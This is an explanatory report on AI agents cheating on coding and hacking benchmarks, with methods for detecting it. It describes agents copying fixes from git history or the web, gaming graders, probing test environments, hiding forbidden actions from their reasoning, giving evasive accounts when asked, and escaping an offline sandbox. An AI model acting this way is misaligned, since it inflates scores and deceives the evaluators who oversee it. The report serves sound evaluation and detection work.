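Programmers usually keep a project in a system called Git, which stores every saved change (a *commit*) with its date and a description. To build a SWE-bench task, the makers copy a project and set its files back to the state just before a bug was fixed, but this doesn't delete the stored history. NIST reports that in 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents were searching this history and finding out how the code had changed later. An agent could do this without an internet connection.

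According to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 study from Cursor, the benchmark's maintainers responded by removing the later commits from the copies they distribute, and did more clean-up in early 2026. This protects only evaluators who switch to the new copies, and Cursor was still using older ones when it ran its study.

When NIST's CAISI searched its own SWE-bench Verified logs for the problem, it found that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes read later commits, though none contained the official fix for the bug it was working on. CAISI had also left internet access open so that agents could install software the projects needed, which gave them a second route to the solution. In two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 read a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair, and passed. NIST reports no such case for the other four models. Grader gaming was slightly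 more common in the same logs. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but would not have worked as real repairs.

These are tiny numbers, and on their evidence an evaluator in 2025 could reasonably have ignored the problem.

### Cursor's study of SWE-bench Pro

Models had memorised less of SWE-bench Pro than of SWE-bench Verified, but Cursor's study showed that agents could still look up much of what they didn't remember.

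Cursor built an auditing agent to judge whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting (Max), had retrieved the known fix or derived its own in each of 731 runs. The agent saw the problem and the full transcript of each run, but not whether the run had passed. It found that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

In 57% of the 731 runs, counting both passes and failures, the model found the accepted fix or the repaired file online and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's stored history. The balance between the two routes probably depends on the set-up. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by the company Datacurve that attributed 18–25% of Claude Opus models' successes on SWE-bench Pro to the stored history.

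Jain doesn't report how often the auditor's judgments matched a person's, so the 63% is somewhat uncertain. The second half of the study doesn't rely on the auditor. Cursor ran the benchmark again in a stricter harness that removed the project's history before the agent started and restored it only for scoring. The harness also blocked the internet, except for package registries, where projects download the software they depend on. Cursor did the same with SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering more programming languages.

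| Benchmark | Model and effort setting | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
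| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

On SWE-bench Pro, the older Claude Opus 4.6 also lost less than one point. Jain gives no error margins. Differences of a point or two could be due to chance, but a 14-point drop over 731 tasks is far too large for that.

The drop is still much smaller than one might expect from the 63%. If Opus 4.8 could not have fixed any of the bugs whose solutions it looked up, its score on SWE-bench Pro would have fallen to about 32%, but it fell only to 73%. If the runs without a lookup would have passed again, the model could fix roughly three-quarters of those bugs without looking up the solutions. The agents that Pang and colleagues tested on BrowseComp behaved similarly after the leaks were blocked.

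The 14 points are only an estimate of how much the lookups raised the score. Blocking the web also removes manuals and discussions that a working programmer would use, so the model may have lost some points it deserved. The estimate could also be too low, because package registries can carry newer versions of the project under repair. In CAISI's logs, one way o3 found solutions was to install such a version and read it. Jain describes the network block as a "best-effort control". Neither measure stops a model from using fixes it remembers from training.

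The comparisons between models changed more than any one score did. Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual by 14.8 points in the standard harness and by 6.0 in the strict harness. More than half of the apparent progress between the two models disappeared when they lost open access to the history and internet. Among the six models in the table, Opus 4.6 rose from last to third, and Composer 2.5 dropped from third to last.

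Jain concludes that *reward hacking*, the field's term for getting a high score by unintended means, is far more common in newer and more capable models. The Claude models fit this pattern, with the gap on SWE-bench Multilingual growing from 0.3 points for Opus 4.6 to 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. Higher effort settings also seem to widen the gap. Opus 4.8 lost between 3.8 and 5.2 points at its three lower settings and more than 8 at the top two. But GPT-5.5 lost slightly less than GPT-5.4, so not every developer's models look up fixes more with each release.

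Cursor sells an AI code editor and has its own model, Composer 2.5. It also builds its own benchmark, CursorBench, from private code and says it prefers this to public tests, so a finding that public benchmarks are unreliable suits the company. But Composer 2.5 had the largest drop in the study, 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, and Cursor says it doesn't consider the model's standard score there reliable. Cursor probably wouldn't have published that if it had wanted to flatter its product.

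The transcripts also show how agents find out that a solution exists. One task came from a bug reported in 2019 in jq, a small program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the test machine, but that copy was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and began to look for the solution. Jain also found that agents tried to look up fixes more often when Cursor instructed them to keep working without stopping.

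In other cases the harness supplies the answer. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on command-line tasks, and developers submit results from their own harnesses to its public leaderboard. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues examined 364 transcripts from the submission ranked first in March 2026. Its harness had given the model a file of notes, which for two tasks clearly contained the exact answers the scoring program expected. When the researchers replaced every run that mentioned the file with one from the next-best submission using the same model, the score fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, low enough for 14th place. Since only two tasks clearly had their answers in the notes, some of the replaced runs may have been legitimate, and the right score could be between the two.

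### Why three audits of Cybench disagree

In a Cybench task, the agent has to find a secret string of text, called the *flag*, by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program or examining some files. A correct flag is supposed to prove that the agent found the weakness. Many of the original contestants' walkthroughs are online, and some include the flag.

Three teams have searched Cybench transcripts for agents that did this. CAISI reviewed logs from its earlier tests. Stein and colleagues used Meerkat, their program, which groups similar transcripts and then has an AI model investigate the groups. Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode ran new tests in 2026 on 22 models from seven developers.

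| | CAISI | Meerkat | Dreadnode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Logs from earlier tests | Existing transcripts in 19 collections | New runs on 23 medium-difficulty tasks |
| What counted | A pass that used a solution found online | A pass in which the agent looked up a walkthrough or tampered with tests | A pass in which the agent searched for the solution or probed the test environment for it |
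| Cases | 4 | 16 | 78 |
| Out of | All attempts | 464 passes | 210 passes |
| Rate | 0.3% | 3.4% | 37.1% |
| Models with a case | 2 | 4 | 20 of 22 |

The rates have different denominators, which is the easiest difference to correct for. CAISI's rate is a share of all attempts, including failed ones, while the other two are shares of successes. Kouremetis and colleagues give CAISI's rate as 0.3%, and NIST reports four cases, which implies roughly 1,300 attempts. Dreadnode's 78 cases are 15.4% of its 506 attempts, still about 50 times CAISI's rate. Stein and colleagues describe their result as about four times what earlier audits had found. That matches the number of cases, 16 against 4, but the percentages differ by a factor of eleven.

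Differences in how the studies define cheating matter more. CAISI counted a case only if the agent had passed by using an online solution, and people checked each one. Stein and colleagues also confirmed their cases by hand. Kouremetis and colleagues judged a search by its purpose, so they counted any query that named the puzzle or the contest, even if it found nothing useful, but not a search for a general technique. By their definition, an agent that searched for a walkthrough, found nothing and then solved the puzzle alone would count as a cheated pass.

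Kouremetis and colleagues also attribute part of the gap to two other choices, but neither explains much of the 37.1%. They included agents that searched their own test environment for the flag, but 161 of the 167 attempts they marked as cheating involved the web. They also counted failed attempts at cheating, which raises the share of attempts with any cheating to 33.0% but doesn't affect the 37.1%, because that figure covers only successes.

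CAISI's agents could reach the web only through general-purpose programming tools, whereas Dreadnode gave its agents ready-made tools for searching the web and reading pages, which makes looking something up a much more obvious step. Dreadnode's models were also mostly newer. The most recent models in CAISI's logs included GPT-5, which accounted for three of the four cases, and o3 accounted for the other. The instructions in Dreadnode's main condition did not discourage searching, and Kouremetis and colleagues suspect that other evaluators' default warnings had suppressed some searching.

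The tools, models, instructions and definitions all differed at once, so the three percentages can't show how much each contributed. The search tool and the broad definition seem the most likely main causes. The figures also measure different things, and 0.3% is not an estimate of how often agents try shortcuts. CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts at shortcuts were much more common than successful ones. Every model in its Cybench logs tried at least once to guess a flag from the wording of the puzzle, and none ever guessed correctly. The UK AI Security Institute also reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat.

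Dreadnode's one model without any flagged attempt in the main condition was DeepSeek-R1-0528, which also failed all 23 tasks.

### What changed when agents were told not to look

Kouremetis and colleagues report two scores for each model. The pass rate, which counts every correct flag, averaged 41.5%. The solve rate, which counts only passes with no sign of cheating, averaged 26.1%. They attribute the whole 15-point difference to cheating, which they say inflated some models' scores up to fivefold.

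They then repeated the test with two sets of instructions. The standard set told agents to solve the puzzle by exploiting the actual weakness and not to search for the flag or a solution. The severe set listed the forbidden actions, said that the evaluators were monitoring the test, and warned that any violation would mean automatic failure.

| | No instruction | Standard instruction | Severe instruction |
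|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes with cheating | 78 of 210 | 30 of 204 | 11 of 185 |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The middle column leaves out xAI's Grok 4.20, which mostly stopped without trying the tasks. For the other 21 models, the standard instruction reduced the number of cheated passes from 75 to 30 and raised the number of clean ones from 130 to 174, so the total barely changed, from 205 to 204. Apparently, the models could solve most of the puzzles whose solutions they had been looking up, and did so when asked.

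The 26.1% therefore underestimates what these models can do unaided. The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had only two clean passes out of ten. With the standard instruction, it had nine out of 11. Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight clean passes out of 19 to 20 out of 20. The instructed solve rates, 34% to 36%, are better estimates, but they may be too high because the contests took place between 2022 and 2024, and a model that remembers a walkthrough from training can produce a clean-looking pass without searching.

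Results for single models are rough because each model tried each task only once per condition. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that a model's total could vary by about four tasks out of 23 by chance, based on how often tasks switched between pass and fail in runs without cheating. In a shorter version on Dreadnode's website, also called *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) writes that the instructions backfired in four models and increased their cheating, but the full paper treats such increases as indistinguishable from noise.

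The overall reduction is too large to dismiss in that way, but it varied by model. Opus 4.8 had cheated or tried to on 65% of tasks, more than any other model, and stopped completely under the severe warning. Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17% in all three conditions. Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating after the severe warning, and in seven attempts the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

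Agents gave up web searches more readily than other shortcuts. Cases involving the web fell from 161 without an instruction to 25 with the severe instruction, while cases of agents probing their own test environment rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had never probed the environment began to do so. The numbers are small, and part of the shift in proportions arose because the agents that searched the web most stopped doing so. Still, an evaluator who bans searching and then checks only the search logs would miss almost half of the remaining cheating.

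An instruction takes almost no effort to add, and Kouremetis and colleagues recommend it as a first layer of protection on top of technical barriers. Those barriers can also fail. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages about how to deceive the benchmark's scoring program.

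Readers can rarely tell from a published security score whether any of this happened. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed reports from the seven developers whose models they tested. Four of the developers evaluate their models' hacking ability, and none of them reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic had described Cybench as "saturated" after Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of it. In Dreadnode's runs without an instruction, the same model passed 20 of 23 tasks, 15 of them cleanly.

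### Lower rates in the newest models

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than their competitors. The figures behind these reports come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests run by Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI models. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan has tested 20 models on it. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

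| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal reports that the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, and that four models with downloadable weights cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. The margins are wide because there are only 25 scenarios. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among models with similar rates means little, but a difference as large as 4% versus 50% is still meaningful. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy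 on conflicts of interest.

The drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that cheating doesn't have to increase with ability, although it seemed to in Cursor's results for earlier Claude models. But these rates can't be compared with Dreadnode's 37.1% to measure progress, because the tests are so different. Gray Swan's scenarios include damage an agent does while pursuing a goal. In one, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. A model could be careful about other people's files and still look up a walkthrough when nobody has told it not to.

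Low rates may also depend on whether a model recognises what a test is for. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to encourage a shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

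If some of Gray Swan's scenarios look like tests of behaviour, their results could understate how often the same model takes shortcuts on a coding benchmark, which looks like a test of skill. This could happen even if Fable 5.2 is not deceiving its testers. A person told that an exam tests honesty will probably be more careful too, which may be a kind of test-wiseness. Gray Swan gives both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1%, but on a set of tempting environments that peralice's group is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

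## How can an evaluator tell a retrieved answer from a derived one?

A correct answer looks the same whether an agent copied it or worked it out. To tell the two apart, evaluators can change what the agent has access to, change the questions, read the record of its work, or look for odd patterns in its answers. The most convincing evidence comes from giving the same agent the same questions with and without access to the source where it could look up the answers.

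### Removing the source

An evaluator can block the pages that leaked the answers and retest the agent on the same items, as Han and colleagues did with search agents and Jain did with coding agents. If accuracy falls, the cause must be either the blocked pages or chance.

The comparison measures how much the source raised accuracy on average. It is much weaker evidence about any single answer, because an agent can answer the same question differently on different runs. If the evaluator blocks the source and reruns only the leaked questions that the agent got right, as Anthropic did for BrowseComp, some answers will be wrong by chance, and the source will seem to have helped more than it did. Han and colleagues avoided this by choosing questions for which the agent had found a copy, regardless of whether its answer was right. An evaluator can also avoid it by rerunning each question twice,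 once with the source available and once with it blocked, and comparing the two reruns.

Blocking a source doesn't stop a model from answering from memory, which can be the larger problem. *Recall not reasoning*, an audit of coding agents by the security company Endor Labs, found that recall of training data was the most common confirmed form of cheating.

The drop in accuracy will also be too small if other copies of the answers remain online, so Han and colleagues recommend several layers of filtering, including checking whatever the agent retrieves for the exact wording of test questions.

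### Changing the question

An evaluator can also change an item so that the published answer becomes wrong. In an invented example, a benchmark asks how long a 240-litre tank takes to empty at 8 litres a minute, and its answer key gives 30 minutes. If the evaluator changes the rate to 6 litres a minute, the correct answer becomes 40. An agent that answers 40 can't have copied the published answer, but one that still answers 30 almost certainly did.

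Changing a number in the question works for answers that an agent remembers as well as for those it looks up, while blocking a website works only for the latter. It also identifies individual cases of retrieval. But it doesn't show where the old answer came from, and an agent that finds a published solution may still get the item right by following the same steps with the new number.

A lower score on the changed items is not enough to show copying. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites several studies in which seemingly meaningless changes, such as paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, greatly altered models' scores. A model could therefore do worse on the new version because its reasoning is fragile, even if it had never seen the old one. The best evidence of copying is that the model gives the old answer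 to the changed question, especially if that answer is a number that an ordinary mistake would not produce.

Some test items are hard to change, such as the date of a treaty or the fix for a real software bug. On coding tests, evaluators can sometimes change the hidden checks instead. In one of Jain's transcripts, an agent obtained the hidden test files and wrote the exact error message they checked for into its code. A second set of tests that checked for a different message would have exposed this. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests adding such tests, which check values the agent has not seen.

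### Catch questions

A *catch question* is one that hardly anyone could answer without looking it up, such as the year of an obscure court ruling. Survey researchers use catch questions in online tests of political knowledge, where some respondents search for the answers, as the political scientists Clifford and Jerit have found. Catch questions don't count towards anyone's score, and researchers use them only to identify who has been searching.

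The share of correct answers gives a rough estimate of how many people looked it up. Suppose 9% of respondents give the right year and the researchers think 1% could have known it. If *k* is the share who know the answer and *L* is the share of the others who look it up successfully, then

correct answers = k + (1 − k) × L

which gives *L* = (0.09 − 0.01) / 0.99, or about 8%. The estimate applies only to that question. People may search more often when they have no idea of the answer, or they may not bother with a question that seems impossible. The method also can't prove that a particular person cheated, since someone might happen to know the ruling.

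Catch questions are harder to write for language models, because a model may have learned the obscure fact in training. The fact needs to be newer than the model, as in LiveBrowseComp, where models without tools got fewer than 2% of the questions right. Catch questions are also useful only on tests that forbid searching, because otherwise a correct answer just means that the agent used its tools.

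A task with no legitimate solution works even better, because any pass proves that the agent took a shortcut. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally created one by misconfiguring a hacking test. The model could not find the secret string by breaking into the intended target, so it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded if the systems had been less secure.

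### Reading transcripts

Reading transcripts shows how an agent reached a particular answer much better than an experiment does, though an experiment is more conclusive about how much a source helped. If an agent downloads a walkthrough, finds the flag in it and submits that flag on the next turn, a reader can see each step. Reviewers can also find leaks that nobody had thought to block. CAISI discovered through transcript review that a configuration file in one of its Cybench tasks contained the answer.

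Finding retrieved answers can require reading many transcripts. CAISI found that only 0.3% of its Cybench attempts succeeded by using a solution found online. At that rate, someone who reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts has a 74% chance of seeing no such case. CAISI therefore has language models read every transcript first.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes using models to review transcripts for cheating. Each reviewing model receives the transcript, the score, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating for that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. For each suspected case, it gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person can check them quickly. It also marks whether the cheating led directly to the solution. Several models review the same transcript,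 and CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

CAISI deliberately started with AI reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the intended one. People then checked the flagged cases and refined the instructions. When the reviewers disagreed, the rule was often unclear, and CAISI rewrote it. The reviewers had trouble working out whether an agent had passed, so CAISI began telling them. They also raised many false alarms on hacking puzzles, because puzzle makers hide answers in so many ways that a legitimate solution can look suspicious. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable.

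False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose 3 of 1,000 transcripts contain successful cheating, and an automated reviewer finds all three but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It will flag about 23 transcripts, about 20 of them wrongly. A person can read all 23, but an evaluator who counted every flag as cheating would report nearly eight times the true rate.

In their Cybench study at Dreadnode, Kouremetis and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript for signs of cheating. They then checked several hundred transcripts by hand and found that Sonnet had missed such signs in those longer than 100 messages. The average transcript had about 111 messages. In some cases, Sonnet missed that an agent had started searching for flag files around step 200.

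They added a program that searched every transcript for telltale text, such as the name of a contest or the word "writeup". The program can't take context into account. A command that reads a flag file is cheating if the agent runs it on its own machine, but it may be the final step of a legitimate attack if the agent sends it to the target. The reviewing model therefore rechecked each case where it and the program disagreed, and a person settled the rest. The design is sensible, but the researchers didn't independently measure the reviewing model's accuracy beforehand, so nobody knows how many cases all four stages missed.

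A transcript also can't show what the agent would have done without the source. An agent may open an answer page after solving the problem, or submit a remembered answer after running some plausible searches. If the transcript is complete and contains no lookup, the agent didn't copy the answer during the test, but it may still have remembered it.

### Asking the model or reading its reasoning

A much easier approach would be to ask the model whether it cheated, or to read the reasoning it writes as it works. AISI tested both in a study published in July 2026. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each made 475 attempts at tasks from its hacking tests, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). AISI did not prompt any of them to cheat. It counted an action as cheating if the rules forbade it or it went outside the scope of the task. A language model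 read the transcripts and looked for attempts to cheat, successful or not. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the results.

| Model | Attempts with detected cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is probably real. With 475 attempts per model, chance could move each figure by two or three percentage points, so the order of models with similar rates means little. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and thinks how developers train their models matters a good deal.

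AISI calls these rates lower bounds because the reviewing model may have missed some attempts. To estimate how many it missed, AISI tested it on examples that people had already identified. The rates are also a poor measure of how much cheating raised scores. AISI staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and the institute says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of those results includes an undetected successful cheat. It would not know about a cheat that both the staff and the reviewing model missed.

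When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often a model acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, and AISI thinks some of these replies may reflect genuine misunderstandings. A model's answer to whether it cheated therefore depends partly on whether it shares the evaluator's definition of cheating. Asking about specific actions, such as whether it searched for a walkthrough, would avoid some of that confusion, but the evaluator would still need to check the reply against the transcript.

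The models' reasoning was also unreliable. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of the cases, because it controls how much it writes at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed all of these cases. AISI could not do this analysis for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

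AISI saw models consider in their reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway. Reasoning can help a reviewer understand why an agent opened a page, but the list of commands it ran is better evidence that it did.

### Patterns in the answers

Sometimes evaluators have only a table of right and wrong answers. They may still be able to find unusual patterns in it with *item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty from the answers alone. Kearns describes a common version for multiple-choice items:

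P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, and *b* is the item's difficulty on the same scale. The item's discrimination, *a*, is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The chance of guessing correctly is *c*, which is 0.25 with four options. If *a* is 1, a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty of a four-option item has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 91% if ability is two units above the difficulty and 34% if it is two units below.

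Suppose a weak test-taker with an ability of −1 answers five very hard items, each with a difficulty of 3. The formula gives a 26% chance of success on each item, barely above guessing, and about a 1 in 800 chance of getting all five right. If the test-taker gets all five right but fails many easy items, the evaluator has a reason to look more closely at those five.

*Person-fit statistics* measure how far a test-taker's answers depart from the pattern a statistical model predicts. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses them to audit language models, applying IRT to 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. But an unusual pattern has many possible causes, such as looking up the hard answers, studying an unusual set of topics or misunderstanding the format of the easy items.

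Widespread lookups affect the score most, but IRT is least able to detect them because they may leave no unusual pattern. If every model finds the answer to the same item, IRT will estimate that the item is easy. If one model finds the answers to most items, IRT will estimate that the model is very able. The method can detect lookups when there are only a few and they don't fit the rest of the responses.

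### What BenchMIRT and Kearns can separate

The formula above assumes that one ability explains all the answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes that if an item rewards both truthfulness and avoiding harm, for instance, the estimate will blend the two. Multidimensional versions of IRT estimate several abilities at once. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, applied one to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying which ability each benchmark was supposed to measure. The analysis found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning.

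BenchMIRT can show when a benchmark measures something other than what it is meant to measure. BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety (−0.06). In one BBQ question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber. A model can answer wrongly because of age bias or because it loses track of who did what. A low BBQ score may therefore reflect a model's reasoning more than its prejudices.

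In principle, a similar analysis might find a dimension for looking things up, if some models had a search tool and some questions were easier to search for than others. Someone would then have to work out what the dimension meant, which can be hard. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that one dimension was too few for HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, but couldn't determine what the additional ones represented.

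BenchMIRT also isn't accurate enough to identify a lookup from a single answer. It predicted whether a model would get an unseen question right with 79% accuracy, compared with 70% for a simpler method based on the model's average score. About one prediction in five was therefore wrong, and the reasons may have nothing to do with cheating.

Kearns tried to separate the effect of ability on test scores from the effects of model size and each test's peculiarities, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 groups of multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Kearns's statistical model represents each score as a weighted mixture of a few underlying abilities plus an error specific to that task. The abilities depend partly on the tested model's size, and the scores follow a curve like the one in IRT.

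A standard analysis of the same scores found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Earlier researchers had interpreted such a factor as general ability. Kearns argues that it mostly reflected model size, because the new analysis found three factors instead, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. But keeping the curve and leaving out model size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The curve therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, and the evidence that this factor represented size is weaker than Kearns suggests. Including size did improve the statistical model's balance of fit and complexity.

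Kearns's method also predicted scores on unseen tasks with less error than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Kearns makes no causal claim, because the study only analyses existing scores.

The separate error for each task could limit how much leaked answers inflate a model's estimated ability. If a model has seen the answers to one task, it will do better on that task than its other results predict, and some of the excess will count as error instead of ability. This does not help if the model gains on every task. An agent that finds answers by searching throughout a test would appear generally capable, and neither BenchMIRT nor Kearns's method could distinguish successful searching from general ability using the scores alone.

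### Calculating how much a score is inflated

To find out how much retrieved answers added to a total score, an evaluator needs the share of items affected and the agent's accuracy on them with and without the source. Let *s* be the share of items on which the agent found the answer. *A* is its accuracy on those items with the source available, *B* is its accuracy on the same items with the source blocked, and *U* is its accuracy on all the others. Then

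score with the source = s × A + (1 − s) × U

score without the source = s × B + (1 − s) × U

The last term is the same in both lines, so it disappears when the evaluator subtracts one from the other:

**inflation = s × (A − B)**

This assumes that blocking the source doesn't affect results on the other items. The formula fits the BrowseComp results of Pang and colleagues well. Agents-A1 found leaks in 11.2% of its runs, and its accuracy on those runs fell by about 45 points when Pang and colleagues blocked the pages. The formula gives an inflation of 5.1 points, which equals the drop in Agents-A1's total score.

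For Han and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam, the formula gives 3.4% × 15 points, or about half a point. That is about 13 of the 2,500 questions.

The share of items whose answers an agent found sets only an upper limit on how much those answers raised its score. If the agent found answers to 3.4% of the items, they added at most 3.4 percentage points, and they added that much only if the agent got all of those items right with the source and would have gotten none right without it.

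### Why comparing affected and unaffected items misleads

Without a rerun, evaluators don't know *B*. Using *U* instead can mislead them, because it means comparing the items where the agent found an answer with those where it didn't, and the two sets may not be equally hard. The invented examples below show how this can produce errors in both directions.

| | Agent searches most on hard items | Leaks are mostly on easy items |
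|---|---|---|
| Share of items affected | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy on unaffected items | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy on affected items, source available | 80% | 95% |
| Accuracy on affected items, source blocked | 40% | 90% |
| Apparent effect (affected minus unaffected) | −10 points | +35 points |
| Actual effect (available minus blocked) | +40 points | +5 points |
| Actual inflation of the total score | 8 points | 1 point |

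In the first example, the leaks doubled accuracy on the affected items, even though they seem to lower it. The agent in the second example could have answered almost all of the affected questions without the leaks, so they helped far less than the enormous amount they seem to.

Han and colleagues' GPQA results resemble the first example, since the leaks' benefit to Sonar Deep Research became visible only when they blocked Hugging Face. On SimpleQA, two of the agents answered every contaminated question correctly and scored about seven points lower on the rest. The leaks may have helped, but each agent had only about 50 contaminated questions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

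### When an agent could have solved the task anyway

Working the formula backwards gives the earlier estimate that Claude Opus 4.8 could have fixed about three-quarters of the bugs whose solutions it looked up on SWE-bench Pro.

Retrieved passes made up 63% of the 87.1% score, or about 55 points, so *s* is 55%. *A* is 100% because the group contains only passes. If the whole 14.1-point drop under Cursor's strict harness was inflation, *B* is about 74%.

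The drop probably doesn't equal the inflation exactly, but small errors hardly affect the conclusion that the model could have solved most of the tasks unaided. If 4 of the 14 points came from losing legitimate help, such as manuals, it could have solved about 82% of them. If memory or a remaining leak inflated the score by another 5 points, the figure would be about 65%.

Jain doesn't give the share of retrieved passes for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, but the formula gives a minimum. The model's score fell by 20.7 points, from 74.7%, so if lookups account for the whole drop, at least 28% of its passes depended on them. The share of passes that involved a lookup could be much higher, as it was for Opus 4.8, because a lookup the model didn't need doesn't add to the drop.

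Dreadnode's solve rate excludes every pass that shows a sign of cheating, which in effect sets *B* to zero. The average solve rate of 26.1% is therefore a lower bound on what the models could do without looking anything up, and the pass rate of 41.5% is roughly an upper bound.

For some models the lower bound is far too low. Claude Opus 4.8 had clean passes on 8 of the 23 tasks (35%), but on 20 (87%) when the researchers told it not to search for solutions. Its earlier lookups are therefore almost no evidence of whether it needed them.

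An evaluator can often tell from a complete transcript how an agent obtained an answer, even for a single item. Whether an agent that looked up the answer could have derived it is a separate question, because the agent never made that attempt. To find out, the evaluator has to block the source and let the agent try.

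## When does using a tool count as part of the ability?

An evaluator who blocks a source to see what an agent can do without it has decided that looking things up isn't part of the skill. Many people who use AI at work would disagree. They care whether an answer is correct, and they would rather have an agent that finds an existing fix in a minute than one that spends an hour working out its own.

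### The argument from real work

Their objection to calling lookup a confound amounts to this argument:

1. A test should predict how well the test-taker will perform at work.
2. People at work search for information and use tools.
3. A system that finds the answer by searching has therefore shown the ability that matters.

Tests are often used to predict performance at work, but they have other purposes. A teacher may give an arithmetic test to decide what to teach next, and a researcher may want to know whether a model can solve problems that nobody has solved before. Neither can learn this from a score that includes lookups. But the premise seems right for someone choosing a product.

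People also search at work. Physicians consult references such as UpToDate, and a security tester would look up known weaknesses, so Dreadnode's main condition was realistic in allowing search.

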